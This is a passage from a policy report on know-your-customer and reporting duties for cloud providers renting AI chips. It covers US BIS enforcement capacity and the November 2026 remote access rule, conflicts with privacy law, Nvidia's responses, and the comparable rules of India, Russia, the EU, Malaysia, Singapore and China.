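Hidden owners are as much a problem for cloud providers as for banks, and the US government has made them somewhat harder to find. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to a new federal register, so a foreign developer can keep its name out of the register by setting up an American shell company.

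Customer checks at cloud providers differ from those at banks mainly in scale. Banks have hundreds of millions of accounts, while few customers anywhere rent thousands of linked chips for months, so officials could read every report about them. A launderer can also pass money through several banks in an afternoon, but a customer who wants to move a large training job has to wait for another cluster of the same size to become free.

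A customer can, however, move a finished model faster than most money. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which downloads in under 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. A court can freeze a bank account and return what is left, but nobody can recover a model once the customer has copied it. A report about training that arrives after the job ends is therefore much less useful than a late report about money.

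Cloud providers may also have a stronger reason than banks not to look closely at their customers. A large bank loses little by closing one account, but a small data centre company that has borrowed money to buy chips for a single customer could fail if it turned that customer away.

### Can BIS act on what it learns?

BIS is small for its workload. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. About 60% of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent most of that on controls against Russia and a new office for the security of information technology supply chains. BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

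According to Torres Trade Law, an American law firm, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, has argued that investigators already have more cases and leads than they can handle. The administration asked Congress for a large increase in BIS's budget for fiscal year 2027. The figures below come from GAO, Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and Mondaq's *More Guards No Guides*.

| | Earlier level | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
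|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 585 (fiscal 2024) | 1,077 |

Congress decides how much of the requested money BIS gets, and new investigators need training before they can take on cases. Mondaq criticises the request for offering nothing for guidance and outreach to exporters. This criticism may be a little harsh, since Torres Trade Law reports that BIS also wants money for licensing reviews and specialist engineers. But *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. Less guidance is a problem for the remote access rule, because data centre operators still don't know how to count several small Chinese customers in one building.

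#### Inspections and penalties

BIS plans to nearly triple its number of overseas enforcement officers, according to Ford, a trade consultant. It is starting from very few. The Center for a New American Security wrote in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

These officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's cooperation to visit a data centre. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, it can put a company on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. Being listed makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. A customer could finish a 90-day training run and download the model within those 120 days.

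Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. Ford points to recent cases against Bosch and Applied Materials as a sign that BIS is getting tougher. All three companies make physical products. BIS does not appear to have fined a cloud provider for letting a customer use restricted chips remotely, which is unsurprising because most such rentals needed no licence until November 2026.

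#### What officials would need

The number of reports largely determines whether BIS can read them. If it received 500 a year and spent 40 hours on each, it would need about 11 full-time analysts. If it received 100,000 and spent the same time on each, it would need more than 2,000, about twice the staff it has requested for the whole agency. The reports will therefore be useful only if the reporting threshold is high, even though a high threshold leaves out small customers such as the military laboratory that wanted 16 chips.

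Analysts would also have to combine reports from different providers, which is practical only if each report names the ultimate parent in a form that a computer can match. Better software could help. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, which the think tank CSIS published after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, predicted from other agencies' projects that modest spending could make analysts five to ten times more productive. However, software cannot supply an owner's name if nobody collected it.

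Officials need other evidence to catch a provider that lies, as the Megaspeed investigation illustrates. Trade statistics are one source. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's recorded server exports to China with China's recorded imports from Taiwan. The Chinese figure was 75 times higher. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it is first sent, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, but the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Officials can use such figures to decide which routes to examine, but not to identify a particular data centre or customer.

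Finally, someone has to decide what to do about a report while there is still time to act. The 2024 proposal gave Commerce little power to stop a training run that had no link to cyberattacks. The remote access rule requires BIS to decide before the service begins, but this may cause delays. If hundreds of data centres apply before the February 2027 deadline, lawful customers will wait in the same queue as suspicious ones.

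### Privacy and conflicts between laws

American law already limits what a cloud provider may tell the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer processing or storage to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to a government agency, with some exceptions. Investigators normally need at least a subpoena to get a customer's name and payment details, and a warrant to get the contents of its files. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to send Commerce customers' names and details of training runs without a subpoena. That may have conflicted with the Act, which a regulation cannot override.

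The Act lets a provider disclose records if the customer consents, so providers could make consent a condition of renting a large cluster. Privacy advocates might object that consent is not freely given when every provider demands it, but this objection is weaker for a company that spends millions of dollars and has its own lawyers than for an individual with one server. Congress could also write an exception, as it did for banks. The Supreme Court upheld banks' basic duty to report in 1974.

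Most of what a government needs to know about a large training run concerns companies. A company's name, its chip-hours and its parent's address reveal little about anyone's personal life, but they may reveal the company's business plans. A competitor would like to know, for example, that a French laboratory has booked 40,000 chips from April to June. Officials would therefore have to keep the reports secret and limit who could use them.

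Foreign law is a harder problem for an American reporting duty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about individuals, including the names of beneficial owners and often the IP addresses of engineers. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over such data is normally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the company may still send the data if it can rely on another ground in the GDPR. A provider in Frankfurt could therefore face an American penalty for withholding a name and a German one for sending it.

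China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese parent company could cite this law to refuse when a provider asks for its share register on behalf of an American agency, whether or not the law applies.

Providers can reduce the conflict by sending only company-level information until investigators formally request personal details. Governments can reduce it further by agreeing to collect reports under their own laws and share them with each other. Licensing avoids some of the difficulty because the provider chooses to apply and can refuse customers who will not let it disclose the necessary facts. This works less well for contracts that the provider signed years before the rule.

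### Would attackers simply use another name?

In 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, studied how foreign attackers abuse American servers and concluded that broad identity checks would do little to stop them. Its members are executives from telecommunications and technology companies, some of which would have had to pay for the checks. Their reasoning is still sound for small accounts, because an attacker can open one under a stolen identity and abandon it within hours.

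The finding is much less relevant to large AI models. A developer that wants 4,000 chips for 90 days can't rely on a stolen credit card, because it has to pay about $35 million, negotiate with sales staff and keep the same account open throughout. It can still set up a genuine company with local directors, as the Chinese company with the suitcases of data did in Malaysia, but that takes time and leaves documents for an investigator to follow.

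NSTAC's conclusion is therefore a good reason to separate the two duties that the 2024 proposal combined. Checking every foreign account would have been expensive, and the people the checks were meant to catch could have avoided them easily. Checking a few very large customers is more likely to work and would cost much less in total.

### Small providers

The i2Coalition objected to the 2024 proposal's broad definition of cloud infrastructure, which would have covered many small companies. Checks cost these companies more, relative to their size, than they cost larger ones. In GAO's study of banks, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks but less than 1% at each of the three largest.

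Checking only customers above a threshold removes most of this burden. If a thorough check costs $10,000, it adds about 0.15% to the price of renting 760 H100s for 90 days, the smallest 90-day contract that would cross the remote access rule's threshold. For a customer who pays $20 a month, the same check would cost 500 times the monthly payment, and even a $5 automatic check would equal a quarter of the first payment.

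The threshold does not help a small company with one very large tenant. Amazon has staff who investigate ownership in many countries, but a new data centre company in Johor may have none, even though it could lose its supply of chips if it makes a mistake. It can hire an investigator, or the government can offer a service that checks a proposed customer against official information. With a shared service, ten providers would not each have to investigate the same company, though officials might hesitate to reveal whom they suspect.

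### Customers who go elsewhere

Egan and Heim warn that a purely American scheme could drive customers abroad, and the 2024 proposal carried that risk. A customer could have avoided the report by moving from Amazon to a Malaysian provider, and could still have used Nvidia chips. The move would have deprived the US government of the information and Amazon of the business.

The remote access rule largely avoids that objection because it covers the chips wherever they are abroad. But it may make American data centres more attractive to Chinese customers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that Chinese companies could legally rent chips even in the United States, and Nanos and colleagues write that these companies are still allowed to build data centres there and use them from abroad. If the rule moved Chinese training runs from Johor to Virginia, American officials could at least inspect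 the building and subpoena the records.

Chinese chips are a more lasting alternative. In *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, says that all Chinese companies will eventually have to rely on domestic chips. He also says that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models. The rule can therefore slow Chinese developers now and still strengthen Chinese chipmakers later.

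The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that chips in overseas data centres could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If Chinese developers lost that third, they would need to increase the rest by half to replace it, which they could not do quickly. However, the estimate is a forecast, and licences or evasion could preserve some access.

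Customers can also replace rented chips with smuggled ones, after which their work no longer appears in any provider's logs. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, equivalent to about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had surged to $2.8 million before the rule took effect. High prices reduce the number of Chinese developers who can afford smuggled chips, but they also reward smugglers for taking greater risks.

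Nvidia makes the broader commercial argument that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). If foreign data centre operators see American chips as a legal risk, they may buy other chips when good ones become available. That concern applies more to sudden licence requirements than to a report that leaves the customer free to continue.

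### The first effects of the November 2026 rule

Some of the changes that people attribute to the rule began before it. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Nvidia had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips. On 3 November, more than two weeks before the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Stan adds that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to new contracts.

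Nvidia's limit and the government's threshold measure different things. A cloud company with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, although those chips would provide almost 15 times the computing that triggers the licence requirement. A company with only 600 H100s could rent all of them to Chinese customers without a licence under section 744.24, but doing so would break Nvidia's limit.

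After the rule took effect, sellers became stricter than the law required. Some told cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The law would have allowed small rentals, recommender systems and anything that BIS licensed. Banks behave the same way when they drop a whole group of customers to avoid checking each one.

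The five-country licence requirement seems to have had an even wider effect. *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article from late November, cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders. Such a halt also affects local banks, hospitals and universities with no connection to China.

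Chan reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, but said it was still assessing the consequences. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia depended on Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment described more than $21 billion of investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it to serve Chinese companies that had reserved computing for five to seven years.

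Nanos and colleagues report that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's findings. The summary does not separate delays from cancellations or give the length of the contracts. If the whole amount came from six-year contracts, it would be about $2.1 billion a year. Some of the business could return once BIS grants licences.

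Other customers may gain from these losses. Thousands of B300s have gone on sale since the rule took effect, and Asian data centres are looking for American tenants. Stan reports that rental prices for the chip fell about 7% in a month. That drop is small for such a sudden change, which suggests that demand elsewhere is still strong, although part of the month came before the rule.

| Effect | Reported | Probable cause |
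|---|---|---|
| Nvidia shortens its list of approved Asian buyers | July | Nvidia's own checks, before the rule |
| Nvidia caps Chinese business at 49% | 3 November | Nvidia's own policy, before the rule |
| Tencent expects delays; Alibaba reviews its plans | 18–19 November | Licence requirement for remote access |
| Sellers refuse cloud companies with any Chinese customers | 26 November | The same requirement, and sellers' caution |
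| Nvidia halts servers for four Southeast Asian countries | Late November | Probably the five-country licence requirement |
| Nvidia demands cloud companies' customer lists | 30 November | Nvidia's own policy, soon after the rule |
| Operators sell chips; banks suspend loans | 4 December | Mainly uncertainty about licences |

These causes are hard to separate fully, because the rule came within days of Jensen Huang's resignation and the publicity about Megaspeed. Chan describes Nvidia's tougher stance on China as a response to the resignation. But reporting to the government can explain hardly any of the disruption, because the rule's only routine reports concern chips for American-headquartered companies in the five countries, and by early December suppliers had had just over two weeks to start preparing them.

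Nvidia's demand for customer lists is the closest thing so far to a general reporting duty. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that cloud companies must name their customers and state how much capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Egan and Heim wanted governments to have roughly this information, and Nvidia gets it before a training run begins. But Nvidia also uses the lists to decide which cloud companies receive scarce chips. It has published neither the requirements nor any limits on how it may use the information. BIS would have to ask for the lists, as it did for Nvidia's sales records in the Megaspeed case.

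## What do other governments ask of data centres and developers?

Governments outside the United States seek information from either the company that runs the machines or the company that builds the model. India and Russia require hosting companies to identify their customers, mainly so that investigators can trace cyberattacks and other crime. The European Union asks developers about their largest models. Malaysia and Singapore have focused mostly on controlling where chips go, and less on who uses them.

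### Hosts in India and Russia

In April 2022 India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that deals with cyberattacks, issued directions to data centres, cloud providers and companies that rent out virtual servers or private network connections (VPNs). For each customer, the provider must record:

- a verified name, address and contact number
- the dates of the rental
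- the internet addresses the customer uses, and the one from which it signed up
- its purpose in hiring the service
- its "ownership pattern"

The provider keeps these records for at least five years after the customer leaves and gives them to CERT-In when ordered to. It has to report cyber incidents within six hours, but it sends no routine reports about customers.

As written, this list would reveal a corporate parent better than the 2024 US proposal, which defined beneficial owners as individuals. If the Singapore subsidiary in the invented example rented its 4,000 H100s in Mumbai, the host would have to record who owned the subsidiary. But the directions do not specify how far up the ownership chain the host must look, so it might stop at an offshore holding company.

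None of these duties depends on whether the customer is building an AI model. If a customer gave its purpose as "training a language model", the host would record that like any other answer. The directions mention AI only in the list of incidents that companies must report, which includes attacks on AI systems. CERT-In could ask for the records of a large AI customer, but it would first have to know which host to ask. Several VPN companies responded to the directions by removing their servers from India in 2022 and serving Indian users from other countries.

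Russia requires hosting providers to join a register run by the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, under a 2023 amendment to its law on information. Since February 2024, only registered providers may sell hosting. They must identify each customer before providing service, for example through the state's online services portal, and cooperate with the security services. The register lists the providers but not their customers or their customers' computing jobs.

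The Russian law defines hosting as supplying computing power to place information in a system permanently connected to the internet. This describes a website better than a training run, so a company that rents out chips only for training might argue that it is not a hosting provider. Both countries' measures can help investigators find out who rented a machine, but neither would alert officials to a large model.

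### Developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report their own large models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. A developer that has booked its chips usually knows before training starts that it will pass the threshold, so it can notify the Commission as early as a report would have been made under the 2024 US proposal.

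The 90-day job in the example falls almost exactly on this threshold. At 34% of peak speed, it takes about 1.05 × 10^25 operations. At 32%, it takes 0.98 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to notify anyone if it did no other training. Few developers will be in that position, because the Act's preamble also counts fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, and would probably count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

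The developer can supply facts that no single host has:

| Question | Host's records | Developer's notice and documents under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation went into the model? | An upper limit for the chips that this host rented out | The total across all hosts |
| What is the model? | Usually unknown | Its design, size and intended tasks |
| What data did it learn from? | Unknown | A description of the data and where they came from |
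| Is it dangerous? | Unknown | Results of the developer's own tests |
| Where did the training take place? | The host's own building | The Act does not expressly require the name of the data centre |

The Commission receives the notice automatically, but has to request most of the technical documents.

A developer outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. Developers of free, openly published models are exempt, unless the model is above the threshold or the Commission has designated it as posing a systemic risk. The representative keeps the documents for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why.

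All this applies only if the developer wants to sell or publish its model in Europe. If the Chinese parent in the example trains a model in Malaysia and offers it only in China, it has no obligations to the Commission. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, the systems American officials worry about most.

It also depends on the developer counting honestly. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and designate one that the developer failed to report. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market. These powers are a serious threat to a company with European customers, but a weaker one to a company that has no European business and publishes its model online for anyone to copy.

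An honest developer can also train a strong model while staying below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its December 2024 technical report that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's 16-bit speed. At 34% of peak speed, that is about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU threshold.

Cloud providers' invoices would help the Commission check what developers declare. If a developer declared 0.9 × 10^25 operations but its invoices covered enough computing for eight times as many, the Commission would have good reason to ask about the difference. But the AI Act does not require cloud providers to report on their customers, so the Commission would have to get the invoices another way.

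### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Companies must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The measure followed US pressure to stem the flow of chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). It covers shipments of chips but not remote access to them, such as an engineer in Shanghai logging in to a server in Johor.

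On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres' operations and their use of advanced chips. The government expects companies applying to build data centres to disclose who will operate them, where they will be, and how many chips they will bring in. Officials could use those figures to compare chips with power supply, the comparison that drew attention to Megaspeed, but they still would not know who was renting the chips.

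Johari also explained why Malaysia had no plans at the time to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law" the government could use. A week later Reuters reported that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, but Johari had identified a real gap in the law, because renting computing power to a Chinese company does not break the 2025 permit rule.

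Singapore relies mainly on its laws against fraud. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says the country expects companies to take account of other countries' export controls, although it does not enforce them. Between February 2025 and July 2026, prosecutors charged four people and four companies with offences that include lying about the purchase of servers. Some of these offences carry up to 20 years in prison. A data centre that openly rents chips to a Chinese developer has deceived nobody, so the fraud laws do not apply to it. Singapore does not appear to require cloud providers to report foreign customers' AI models.

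A reporting duty on data centres in Singapore would not cover most of the chips that Singapore companies buy. Tham (2026) reports in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips are in use there. Sellers send nearly all the rest straight to other countries. A duty on companies registered in Singapore might reach the resellers and subsidiaries that rent those chips.

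### How the five countries answered the US rule

None of the five countries that now need US licences for advanced chips appears to have responded by passing a customer-reporting law. Malaysia and Indonesia told data centres to be more careful, Singapore offered to help American inspectors, Thailand played down the effects, and Brazil began to assess them.

Malaysia's response went furthest, and it has a lot of investment to protect. Data centre and cloud investment totalled RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Johari told operators to comply with the rule and promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once the requirements were clear, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify how licensing would work when a data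 centre serves third parties.

After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, Tan reports. The advice is easy to follow because it names the companies to avoid, but it would not cover a new company with different directors.

Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data centres to know both their customers and what those customers use the computing for. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) calls the second principle "Know Your Customer's Workload". Indosat could have applied customer checks to INF Tech, which rented under its own name. Checking workloads is harder, since a host usually has to rely on the customer's description of a job. Hafid presented both principles as expectations and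 announced no new penalty for ignoring them.

She also reassured the public that most AI services, including recommender systems, fall outside the US rule. This is true of the restriction on Chinese companies' remote access, but Indonesian data centres still need a licence for the chips themselves, even if an Indonesian shop will use them for product recommendations.

Narit Therdsteerasukdi, head of Thailand's Board of Investment, welcomed the extra reporting as a way to make the industry more transparent. He told bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business newspaper, that the rule should not affect investment because the country's main digital investors are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But suppliers send their monthly reports on those companies' chips to the US government, and the US rule does not entitle Thai officials to copies.

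On 17 November, the Brazilian government was still studying the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, warns that the rule could affect the purchase of a federal supercomputer as well as private data centres. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that BIS put Brazil on the list because of a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. If so, BIS was concerned about one prospective customer, and requiring reports on that customer's use might have been enough.

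### What China asks of its own companies

Chinese officials have several ways to learn about foreign chips, but no published rule appears to require every company to declare the ones it owns or rents.

The Chinese authorities have paid most attention to chips inside China. Reuters reported in November 2025 that they had told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials can enforce such an order only if someone tells them which chips each project has. In December, the Financial Times reported that regulators were discussing an approval process for Nvidia's H200, in which buyers would explain why Chinese chips could not meet their needs. Both measures serve China's aim of relying less on American suppliers.

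Information about Chinese companies' computing abroad would come from rules written for other purposes. A Chinese company generally has to register or seek approval for a foreign investment, such as setting up a subsidiary to run a data centre. It also needs a security assessment before exporting "important data" or personal information about more than a million people. The assessment requirement covers data carried on a hard drive as well as data sent over a network, so the company that flew its training data to Kuala Lumpur in suitcases may have needed an assessment, depending on the data. A company that rents computing through an existing subsidiary and trains on public web pages might have nothing to file.

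Even so, Beijing can probably find out more than Washington about Chinese companies' use of chips in Malaysia, because it can question the parent companies directly, though it has little reason to share their answers.

### One report, three countries

A complete report on the Singapore subsidiary's job in Malaysia would combine facts from companies in four countries, including the American supplier's. Each government can most easily compel the companies on its own territory.

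| Fact | Who has it | Government best placed to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the subsidiary | The subsidiary and Singapore's company registrar | Singapore |
| Which chips it used, and for how long | The cloud provider and data centre | Malaysia |
| Who bought the servers | The American supplier | United States |
| What the model is for | The parent company | China |

Singapore's government may already have a record of who controls a company registered there, which is the fact that matters most under the US remote access rule. Companies in Singapore must keep a register of their controllers, including corporate owners, and file the details with the registrar. Officials can see the entries, but the public cannot. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary has filed honestly, officials could identify the parent in minutes, while a data centre in Johor might spend weeks on it.

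No treaty appears to provide for the routine exchange of reports about computing customers. Governments can share banks' reports more easily, because the financial intelligence units of more than 170 countries and territories exchange information through a network called the Egmont Group. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if the two sides have agreed on how to protect it.

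Criminal investigators can request help from other countries under mutual legal assistance treaties. The United States has had one with Malaysia since 2009. Requests often take months, and countries commonly refuse them if the conduct would not be a crime under their own law or if helping would harm their security. A request about smuggled servers and false declarations has a good chance of success, but one about a Chinese company that lawfully rented chips in Johor has a poor chance, for the reason Johari gave about Speedmatrix.

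Export control officers can also visit a data centre if the host country and the company agree. BIS's check on Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has offered to help with more checks. The host country can withdraw its help at any time, and adding the company to an export control list in response would not tell BIS who was using the chips.

Host governments also need information from the United States. Singapore has complained of getting little American help with Supermicro's records, and Johari says Malaysia cannot act on alleged re-exports until someone produces the shipping manifests.

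Relations with Singapore have since improved. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that senior officials discussed Megaspeed in Washington on 12 and 13 November and agreed to continue. Days later the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, offered to work with Indonesia too, but said only trusted partners would keep their access, according to *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (Antara News, 2026). The United States could therefore ask for customer information in return for chips. Neither government has announced such a deal.

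If governments did agree to share reports, they would have to settle what to count. The same job would appear as 4,000 chips in Malaysia's planned disclosures, 63 million TPP under the US rule and about 10^25 operations under the AI Act. India's records need not mention size. For officials in one country to match a shared report with records from another, it would have to include the chip model, the duration, the share of peak speed and the name of the ultimate parent.
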